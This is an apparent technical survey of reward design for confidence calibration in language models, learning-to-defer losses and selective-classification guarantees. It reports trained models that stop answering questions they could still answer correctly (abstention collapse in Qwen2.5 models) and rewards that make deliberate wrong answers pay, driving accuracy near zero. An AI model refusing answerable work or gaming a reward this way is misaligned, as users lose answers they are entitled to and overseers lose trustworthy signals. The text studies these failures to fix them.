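Many rewards are highest on average when a language model's stated confidence q equals its chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, compared such rewards on mathematics problems and HotpotQA, using the small open models Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B.

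The rewards for right and wrong answers can vary with the model's stated confidence, q, in any way that meets two conditions. First, for honesty to be best, a small increase in q must raise the reward for a right answer and lower the reward for a wrong one in the ratio 1 − q to q. At q = 0.8, for example, a model that raises q slightly risks four points to gain one, which raises its expected reward only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Second, to prevent deliberate errors, a right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

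These conditions allow rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right. Under RLCR's Brier reward, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. A hybrid reward gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With this reward, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05.

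The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath, a large set of mathematics problems. The "Overconfidence" and "Underconfidence" rewards are more lenient towards the error they are named after, and higher numbers mean a stronger tilt.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 67.4% | 0.53 | 0.32 | +0.32 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.18 | +0.18 |
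| Overconfidence-4 | 66.9% | 0.75 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Brier, as in RLCR | 66.8% | 0.82 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 67.7% | 0.83 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 66.8% | 0.85 | 0.05 | +0.01 |

Every reward below the first row is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, yet the calibration error ranges from 0.18 to 0.02. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes some inaccurate confidences very little. At a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by only 0.004. A proper score determines the best confidence to state, but training may never reach it if the penalty for missing it is tiny.

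The training algorithm matters too. GRPO normally divides rewards by how much they vary within a group of answers. Earlier research had linked this step to overconfidence, so Tan and colleagues removed it.

The model trained with the Brier reward had low calibration error overall, but its calibration varied with problem difficulty. On the easiest third of BigMath, it was right 95% of the time, but its average confidence was 9 percentage points lower. On the middle third, its confidence was 3 points too low. Since it was slightly overconfident overall, it must have been overconfident on the hardest third, by roughly 20 points. A user who works mainly on hard problems therefore couldn't rely on its stated confidence.

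Tan and colleagues also tested two rewards that can favour a deliberate error. The first was the log score with a bonus of 1 for a right answer. Damani and colleagues had found that this reward did little harm on real questions. The second doubled the Brier penalty, so an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate error whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5. On DeepMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, both rewards reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to about zero.

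The damage depended more on the question in a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed per question. When both removed paragraphs were irrelevant, accuracy was 53% with the doubled Brier penalty and 63% with the right-or-wrong reward. When both were needed for the answer, accuracy was 10% with the penalty and 21% with the right-or-wrong reward. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reducing the weight of the log score to about a fifth restored accuracy on all four data sets.

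In one case, accuracy fell even though the reward gave no incentive to answer wrongly. On DeepMath, accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems was 33%, 23% and 29% with the hybrid reward, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% with the right-or-wrong reward.

### What a low calibration error can hide

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3 8B on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. The model's calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its average confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

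Their results for separate data sets were weaker. The table covers 500 questions from each.

| Data set | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 0.459 | 0.085 |
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 0.543 | 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 0.407 | 0.164 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 0.242 | 0.211 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model's average confidence was about 0.48, roughly 20 percentage points below its accuracy. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was about 0.44, which was 16 points above its accuracy. Pooling answers across datasets can cancel opposite errors like these, which may partly explain why the overall figure looks better than most of the figures for individual datasets.

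Guo and colleagues also sampled repeated answers to 500 questions. When the model's stated confidence was between 0.5 and 0.7, only 38% of the answers were right. More than a third of the questions fell in this range, where many users would have to decide whether to trust an answer. At 0.7 or above, 78% of the answers were right, and below 0.3, 10% were. The confidence was thus much better at separating likely correct answers from unlikely ones than at giving exact probabilities.

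The wording of the request also affected calibration. On a 500-question test, the model had an ECE of 0.133 when it stated confidence as a decimal and 0.234 when it used an integer-style format. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, had an ECE of 0.039, but it gave mostly low confidences and was right only 21% of the time.

Training still improved calibration more than rescaling the original model's stated confidence did. In another comparison, the best rescaling method reduced the ECE from 0.357 to 0.166, but 53% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. The trained model had an ECE of 0.036, and only 3% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5. But Guo and colleagues caution that their analysis of the model's internal workings doesn't prove that its confidence is the true probability of being right.

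They trained another version to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, about 57%. On average, responses without the marker were right 59% of the time and those with it 15%. The marker is a form of Chow's rule with one fixed threshold, so a user who needs a different threshold can't get a probability from it.

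### The learned numbers compared

The table shows what each method would learn for a group of similar cases in which the best answer is right 90% or 70% of the time. It assumes two labels, hints on every image with λ = 0.1, a gambler's payoff of 1.5 and an expert who is right 80% of the time.

| Method | Learned number | Value at 90% | Value at 70% | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
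| Ordinary log loss | Highest label probability | 0.90 | 0.70 | The number itself |
| Hint loss | Confidence c | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 − λ(1 − c)/c |
| Gambler's loss | Reserve r | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 − r(o − 1)/o |
| ConfidNet | Predicted probability x of the true label | 0.82 | 0.58 | (1 + √(2x − 1))/2 |
| Extra-label loss | Output s for the likeliest label | 0.50 | 0.39 | s/(1 − s_defer) |
| One-vs-all loss | Output for the likeliest label | 0.90 | 0.70 | The number itself |
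| Asymmetric softmax | Highest label probability | 0.90 | 0.70 | The number itself |
| Proper score with a large enough bonus for being right | Stated confidence q | 0.90 | 0.70 | The number itself |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Stated confidence q | Any value | Any value | Not recoverable |

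## Whether the option to defer damages training

A model that can defer a case may stop learning how to decide it. The hint loss has one form of this problem because it gives the network the labels for its most difficult images. The damage can be worse for classifiers that defer to experts and language models that abstain, even when the best policy under their loss or reward is the right one.

### How a deferral price blurs the labels

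Mozannar and Sontag's extra-label loss works well when there is no penalty for consulting the expert. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding a penalty can prevent the classifier from fitting even its training images.

The general form of the loss gives each option a weight equal to the highest possible penalty minus the option's own penalty. Suppose there are 100 classes and deferring adds a penalty of 0.1. The right label has a penalty of 0, a wrong label has a penalty of 1, and deferring to an expert who is wrong has a penalty of 1.1. On an image that the expert gets wrong, the right label has a weight of 1.1, each of the 99 wrong labels has a weight of 0.1, and "defer" has a weight of 0. The weights add up to 11, so the right label has only 10% of the total weight, compared with 100% in ordinary training.

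With K labels and a deferral price d, the best output for a label with probability η on such images is

(η + d) / (1 + K·d).

If the two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, their best outputs are 0.073 and 0.027. The order is still correct, so the loss remains Bayes consistent. But the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.045, and a network with limited training data can easily rank the wrong label first.

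Mozannar and Sontag's original version takes the highest cost separately for each image, as Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge. It gives the wrong labels no weight on images the expert gets right, so the blurring affects only the images the expert gets wrong, where a good classifier matters most.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the general form on CIFAR-100 with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the penalty for deferring from 0 to 1, the small network's training accuracy fell significantly and its label probabilities became more even. Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all loss had the same weakness when Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to include the penalty.

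### Adding the price after training

Narasimhan and colleagues fix this by leaving the penalty for deferring out of the classifier's training. In one version, a single network learns the label probabilities with ordinary log loss and the expert's chance of error with a separate yes-or-no output. In use, the system defers when the classifier's estimated chance of error is at least the expert's plus the penalty, so changing the penalty requires no retraining. They prove that the average errors in these two estimates limit how much the system's loss can exceed that of the best possible system.

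In the other version, the developer freezes the classifier and trains only the "defer" output, with a loss that weighs the classifier's mistakes against the cost of the expert. This version did better than the first on an artificial problem with a linear classifier, which can't estimate probabilities well. On images, the first version did slightly better. Both usually beat the joint losses, especially when the system deferred few images. When the expert's cost was high, the joint losses did worse than the small network trained with no option to defer. A weak first-stage classifier still limits both versions, because no later step improves it.

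Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, found a way to keep the price in joint training. They noticed that the best rule compares the expert only with the likeliest label, so the extra weight doesn't have to go to all the others. Nobody knows the likeliest label in advance, so their loss uses whichever label the network currently ranks first:

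−log s_y − d · 1[expert wrong] · log(largest label output) − (1 − d) · 1[expert right] · log s_defer.

When the penalty for deferring is 0.1 and the expert is wrong, the right label now gets at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the weight, however many classes there are. The loss is also Bayes consistent.

They tested the change on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. The table shows the average loss per 100 images, counting 1 for each error and adding the penalty for each deferral.

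| Deferral price | Extra-label loss | Repaired | One-vs-all | Repaired | Asymmetric softmax | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.7 |
| 0.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.3 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 42.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 50.7 | 25.2 | 35.1 | 23.4 |

At a deferral penalty of 0.4, the original and repaired extra-label systems both deferred about 12% or 13% of images, so deferral penalties came to about 5 points for each. Nearly all of the 11-point difference between them therefore came from wrong decisions. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the gains were smaller, and at low penalties the repair sometimes made no difference.

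### When more experts make the system worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding experts can cause underfitting even when there is no penalty for consulting them. An extra expert should never hurt an ideal system, which can always ignore that expert. The researchers trained a small network on ImageNet with simulated experts who each knew a different group of dog breeds. Going from four experts to twenty raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with the extra-label loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss.

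Each added expert shrinks the labels' best outputs under the extra-label loss. With twenty experts who are each right 75% of the time, each label's probability is divided by 16 (one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies), so a label with a probability of 0.7 has a best output of about 0.04. This doesn't fully explain the one-vs-all result, because the best outputs under that loss don't depend on the number of experts. A likely reason is that the one-vs-all loss adds a full term for every expert, so learning to predict twenty experts can crowd out learning the labels in the layers they share.

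Their fix, called PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training image, the one with the highest current network output among those who were right. The sum in the divisor then becomes the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. A label with a probability of 0.7 therefore keeps a best output of at least 0.35. With twenty dog experts, PiCCE reduced the error rate from 48.0% to 41.3% for the extra-label loss and from 66.6% to 42.3% for one-vs-all.

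The damage also appeared with real human experts. On the MiceBone image set, increasing the number of experts from two to eight raised the extra-label system's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%. On another set, Chaoyang, the extra-label system's error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.4% and PiCCE's rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, so PiCCE reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

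PiCCE's proof of Bayes consistency needs an extra condition. Adding the best expert to any set of other experts must raise the chance that at least one is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition could fail if the most accurate expert is mostly right in cases where the others are already right.

### Separating the labels from the experts

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) argues that PiCCE can leave good experts unused. If two experts are right on an image, training raises the higher of their two outputs and lowers the other. The expert with the lower output is then even less likely to be picked, so a small early difference can become permanent. In an artificial test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that several experts got right, even though the specialist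 was the better choice.

They trace the trouble to making labels and experts compete for the same probability. Their own loss has a softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output, u_j, for each of J experts:

−log p_y − (w/J) · Σ_j [log loss of u_j for whether expert j was right].

The label outputs receive the same signal as in ordinary training, whatever the experts did. Training raises each correct expert's output regardless of the other experts. Dividing by J keeps the experts' total weight at w as the number of experts grows. At the minimum of the loss, the outputs equal the true label probabilities and each expert's true probability of being right, so the system can compare them directly.

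Montreuil and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped heavily. The "classifier" columns show how accurate each network would be if it classified every image itself.

| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary training, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
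| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Extra-label loss | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Random-choice loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Only the system trained with the separate-outputs loss beat a classifier that could not defer, by about 1 percentage point. The extra-label loss damaged the classifier less than it damaged the decisions about when to defer. With 32 experts, the classifier trained with this loss was 87% accurate, but the whole system was only 71% accurate, so it would have done much better by never deferring.

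The asymmetric softmax gave the best-calibrated estimates in most tests with a single expert, but here its classifier got much worse as the number of experts grew. Its estimate for each expert depends on the label scores, so correcting errors in those estimates also changes the label scores, and these changes add up across experts. The random-choice loss, from Mao, Mohri and Zhong, left the classifier no better than chance. Under this loss, once the model puts enough probability on deferring to experts who are correct, the label scores get almost no training signal.

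Copying experts tests the explanation more directly, since copies add no knowledge. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Montreuil and colleagues copied eight experts to make groups of 16 and 32. Separate outputs did better than the extra-label loss in all 36 matched comparisons. They were still more than 2 points better when the labels and experts had entirely separate networks, so the gain didn't depend on which layers they shared. When the researchers added penalties for deferring, the system answered 94% of images itself at the highest penalty and 77% with no penalty, while the classifier's accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 92.0%.

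The differences were much smaller in a test with real human answers. Montreuil and colleagues froze a trained image network and fitted only the last layer, using up to 20 crowdworkers' answers per image from CIFAR10H. With 20 answers, separate outputs reached 96.2% accuracy, one-vs-all 96.0% and the extra-label loss 95.6%. Protecting the classifier doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to defer. On a forest cover data set, the system with separate outputs was 93.4% accurate, but its classifier alone would have reached 94.1%.

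### How a language model can stop answering

Training a language model with the option to abstain can lead it to abstain every time, even on questions it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens under the usual marking scheme, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question rather than abstaining. The model computes a score v and converts it to a = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). Answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) marks on average, where p is the chance of being right. Developers usually also add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the original model and is supposed to prevent extreme changes. If v₀ is the original model's score and β the strength of the penalty, the total push on v is

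a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the bracket comes from the reward, and the second is the pull back to the original model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that hardly ever answers gets almost no reward signal for answering and almost no pull back to the original model.

If every question had its own score, this would only slow training down. The bracket would still have the right sign, and each question would settle on the correct side of Chow's threshold when β is small. A real model uses shared weights, so training it to abstain on difficult questions can also push it to abstain on easy ones. In Che and colleagues' simulation, p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.2 for the other half. With λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 marks on average, but answering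 a difficult one loses 3.4, so training pushes the shared weights strongly towards abstaining.

In the models they analyse, collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question in the training mix loses marks on average.
- The decisions to answer all depend on a shared internal signal of limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse. In the simulation, for example, setting λ to 1 makes answering everything worthwhile on average, so the model keeps answering.

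The KL penalty is usually too weak to rule out collapse, where the model abstains on every question. Che and colleagues calculate that, for a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, total abstention scores better than the original behaviour, even after the penalty, whenever the penalty's weight β is below 0.116. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. In theory, measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would help, because that penalty grows without limit as the model stops answering.

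The collapse is easy to miss during training because the reward curve looks like steady improvement. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time, because the model answers fewer questions and so loses fewer marks. The model can eventually start answering again, since the shared signal slowly learns to separate easy questions from difficult ones, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how much the signal still has to learn.

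### The collapse in two models

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short factual questions. The model's first word had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read *a* directly. They built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points.

They then tracked 500 held-out questions that the model was good at. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had learned not to answer questions it could still get right.

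A control run omitted only the reward signal from the difficult questions. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which shows that the difficult questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. After the collapse, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below one part in a billion. At the same step in the control run, the gradient from the reward was 108.

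The 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10, although it started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered before step 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still often refused questions it could answer. Che and colleagues trained the larger model only once, and the smaller one never recovered in the time they trained it.

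The collapse may explain why the Reinforced Hesitation model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. TruthRL didn't collapse, but Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was only 1 and that, on its training questions, answering probably didn't lose reward on average.

### A mandatory confidence report

Che and colleagues' remedy is to require an answer and a confidence, q, for every question during training, and to apply a threshold only once the model is in use. The reward is

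α·v + 1 − (v − q)²,

where v is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a constant, α = 1 gives the reward used in RLCR. Che and colleagues recommend an α above 1. With α = 1, a model that is always wrong and reports a confidence of 0 gains nothing from a small improvement in accuracy, so training could get stuck there.

Training adjusts q in proportion to p − q, with no factor that goes to zero as the model becomes cautious. So it strongly corrects a model that reports 0.01 on a question it gets right 90% of the time.

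With α = 2 and the same mix of questions, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear layer, and haven't tested whether the method works when the model writes its confidence in words. They also tested only one family of models, on mixes designed to cause collapse, and only with refusals in the first word, so a model that reasons at length before deciding may behave differently.

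### How GRPO loses the penalty

A separate problem affects GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Che and colleagues found that this division can erase the penalty for a wrong answer, as did *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a high one, H, for a share ρ of the responses and a low one, L, for the rest. The average and standard deviation are

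average = ρH + (1 − ρ)L

standard deviation = (H − L)·√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

A response with the high reward is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the average, and one with the low reward is ρ(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

high: +√((1 − ρ)/ρ)

low: −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The difference H − L cancels out. For example, if a model abstains six times and gives two wrong answers, each wrong answer counts as −1.73 and each abstention as +0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Groups in which every response gets the same reward give no training signal.

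Che and colleagues worked out what this does to a model that rarely answers. A group of G responses then contains at most one answer, which counts as +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The average push towards answering is proportional to

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82, but this training encourages the model to answer anything above 0.5. It therefore teaches the model to make guesses that the penalty was meant to prevent.

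When the model answers more often, mixed groups become common and the penalty affects training again. For questions with a p between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects oppose each other and the answer rate settles at around 1/G, so the number of responses per group, G, determines how often the model guesses. A common fix, which discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones, doesn't restore the penalty.

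Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small layer on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Their full training runs left out the division, so they haven't shown the shift to 0.5 in a fully trained language model.

### Keeping abstention as an action

The lost penalty also helps explain why Qwen3-4B failed to adapt when each training question stated a random threshold, t. The original researchers attributed this failure to noise. In a repeat of that training, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, which gave the model little basis for distinguishing strict targets from lenient ones. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 didn't help.

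The paper's own method, RLEC, still lets the model abstain during training but drops the division. Without it, a wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 0.9 but only 0.11 at a target of 0.1, so the strictest targets would dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so no reward or penalty exceeds 1. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it multiplies all the rewards for a question by the same positive number.

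The method raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it barely distinguished them even without the division, so dropping the division was necessary but not enough.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions with targets from 0 to 0.9, then tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. TruthRL and the earlier random-threshold method hardly changed with the target. When the RLEC model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward.

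An accuracy of 81% is still well short of a 90% target. The model missed its targets by the most on factual questions. On SimpleQA, its selective accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below target, so it still answered too many questions wrongly instead of deferring.

RLEC and RLCR performed about equally well overall. The researchers scored both at every target, using RLEC's rewards with b = 1. With the 4B model, RLCR averaged 0.235 and RLEC 0.214, although RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy. With a 30B model, RLEC averaged 0.261 and RLCR 0.236. RLCR's model output confidence only in steps of 0.1, whereas RLEC's model adjusted to targets 0.01 apart on competition mathematics. Each result comes from a single training run.

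### What would settle the disagreement

Che and colleagues conclude that developers should keep abstention out of training, but RLEC's models learned to abstain during training without abstaining on every question. Dropping the division can't explain the difference, because Che and colleagues' models collapsed without it. RLEC also used no KL penalty, but by Che and colleagues' account that should matter little, because the penalty loses its effect just when it is needed.

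The training mix is a more likely explanation. Many of RLEC's targets were low, which made answering worthwhile. With these targets, a model that answers everything loses marks on average only if it is right less than about 58% of the time at the start of the schedule, or 41% at the end. The finished 4B model was right on 57% of test questions, so the first condition for collapse probably didn't hold for much of the training. RLEC's models could also reason before refusing, while Che and colleagues' models had to decide with their first word.

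A decisive experiment would train models with RLEC mostly on questions they can't answer, with targets high enough that answering everything loses marks throughout. One RLEC model would refuse in its first word and another after reasoning, while a third model would learn from the mandatory confidence report on the same questions. The experiment would measure how often each model answers questions that it gets right when forced to answer. If the RLEC models keep answering them, abstention can safely remain an action. If they stop within a few steps, RLEC's success depended on an easier mix of questions. The runs would have to last at least 8,000 steps, because Che and colleagues' larger model appeared to be stuck abstaining for the first 6,000.

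## What guarantees of accuracy hold, and under which conditions

A hospital that lets a model decide some cases alone will want to know how often those decisions are right. With a calibrated model, there is a simple guarantee. If the model answers only when its confidence q is above a threshold t, then

selective accuracy = average q over the answered cases > t.

The equality follows from calibration, and the inequality holds because every answered case has a q above t.

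A model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer but is right only 60% of the time breaks this guarantee. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers every question, so its selective accuracy is 0.6. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in open language models. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on extracting structured data to 80% on one set of factual questions.

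A small calibration error can also matter when coverage is low, because all of it may fall on the answered cases. If the calibration error is e and the coverage is c, selective accuracy can be as much as e/c below the threshold. With an error of 0.03 and a coverage of 20%, a threshold of 0.9 guarantees a selective accuracy of only 0.75.

### When the model can't represent the best rule

The Bayes consistency of the extra-label loss guarantees nothing for a network too limited to represent the best rule. Among the rules such a network can represent, the one with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest errors.

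In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built an artificial problem in which the expert is always right in one region and a straight line separates the two labels everywhere else. A linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could therefore make no errors together, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. The extra-label loss includes −log s_y on every case, so the classifier has to fit even the cases it should defer to the expert.

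Their own loss is, up to a constant factor,

−log s_y if the expert is wrong,

−log(s_y + s_defer) if the expert is right.

When the expert is right, this loss reaches zero even if all the probability is on "defer", so the classifier can ignore that case.

Researchers write H for the set of models that training can choose from, such as all linear models. Let R(h) be the average deferral loss of a model h, and S(h) its average surrogate loss. A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if the following holds:

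if some model in H has R = 0, then every model in H that minimises S also has R = 0.

This guarantee applies only when a perfect model exists. An H-consistency bound applies to every data distribution and also to models that don't quite reach the minimum:

R(h) − R*(H) + M_R ≤ Γ(S(h) − S*(H) + M_S).

R*(H) and S*(H) are the lowest losses that any model in H can achieve. The function Γ converts excess surrogate loss into a limit on excess deferral loss. M_R and M_S are minimizability gaps, the difference between the best loss for a single model in H and the average loss if the best model in H could be chosen separately for each case. Both gaps are zero when H is unrestricted. When H is restricted, M_S can be large, and the bound may then guarantee very little even after perfect training.

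*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that Mozannar and colleagues' loss is also Bayes consistent, which had been an open question. The table covers the case of one expert and no extra penalty for deferring.

| Loss | Bayes consistent | H-consistency bound | Realizable H-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed loss | No | No | Yes |
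| Extra-label loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-vs-all loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues' loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random-choice loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In ordinary classification, an H-consistency bound implies realizable H-consistency for common losses, because the minimizability gaps vanish when a perfect model exists. In deferral the gaps may not vanish, so the extra-label loss can have a bound and still fail to find a perfect pair of linear classifier and linear deferral rule.

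For Mozannar and colleagues' loss, Γ(x) = √(2x). If the gaps are zero, training must bring the excess surrogate loss below 0.00005 to guarantee an excess error of at most 0.01. For the random-choice loss with n labels, Γ(x) = (n + 1)x, so with ten labels an excess surrogate loss of 0.0009 is enough. The random-choice loss's bound also holds when deferring carries an extra penalty.

In a 2025 paper on routing among several experts, Mao and colleagues showed that the square-root bound improves if close calls are rare. When the best decision always beats the next best by some fixed margin, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess surrogate loss. This assumes that the hypothesis class H contains the best possible rule.

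Further conditions apply when the predictor is fixed and only the deferral rule is trained. Mao proved realizable H-consistency for this case when the cost of deferring is constant. The 2025 paper extended the proof to costs based on errors, but with three or more parties to choose from, the result holds only if at most one of them is right on any given case. Most real groups of experts would violate that condition.

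These guarantees made little difference on real data. In the 2024 tests, six losses with different guarantees all scored between 96.3% and 96.8% on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, and between 91.6% and 92.2% on hate speech.

### Why a perfect rule can be hard to find

Mozannar and colleagues also proved that learning a linear classifier together with a linear deferral rule is computationally hard. Even if a pair with zero errors exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin flip, unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that most researchers believe to be hard. Without deferral, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

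The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, in which a case is positive only if it lies on the correct side of two flat boundaries. Suppose the expert always answers "negative". A system can then make no errors by deferring every case on the wrong side of one boundary and using the other boundary to classify the rest. An algorithm that finds this deferral rule and classifier would also solve the original problem.

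This doesn't contradict realizable H-consistency, which describes the minimum of a loss but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Mozannar and colleagues' loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck before the minimum. The random-choice loss has all three guarantees in the table, yet it gave the lowest system accuracy in Montreuil and colleagues' tests with overlapping experts.

For moderately sized data sets, Mozannar and colleagues find the best linear pair exactly with a mixed-integer linear program, which searches over two yes-or-no variables for each training case. They also bound the difference between its error on new cases and its error in training. The bound assumes that no training case lies too close to either boundary. One part of it is

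10·√(log(2/δ)) / √(n × expert's error rate),

where n is the number of training cases and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 cases, an expert who is wrong 20% of the time and a δ of 0.05, this part alone is 0.43. The method may work much better than that, but the bound doesn't show it.

### Testing a threshold on held-out cases

A guarantee from held-out data requires labelled cases that were not used in training and come from the same source as future cases. It doesn't depend on the loss, the size of the network or whether training reached a minimum.

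Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use such cases to choose a threshold that keeps the selective error rate below a limit with a stated probability. Suppose a developer fixes the threshold in advance, and the model answers m held-out cases without an error. If its true error rate were b, the chance of this would be (1 − b)^m. The upper limit on the error rate is the b that solves

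(1 − b)^m = δ.

For 300 answers and a δ of 0.05, b is 0.0099, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the model makes k errors, the limit solves

Σ C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

Three errors in 300 answers raise the limit to about 2.6%.

A developer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes has 20 chances to pass a threshold by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, by the number of thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 held-out cases. Dividing δ by 13 raises the upper limit on the error rate after 300 error-free answers from 1% to 1.8%.

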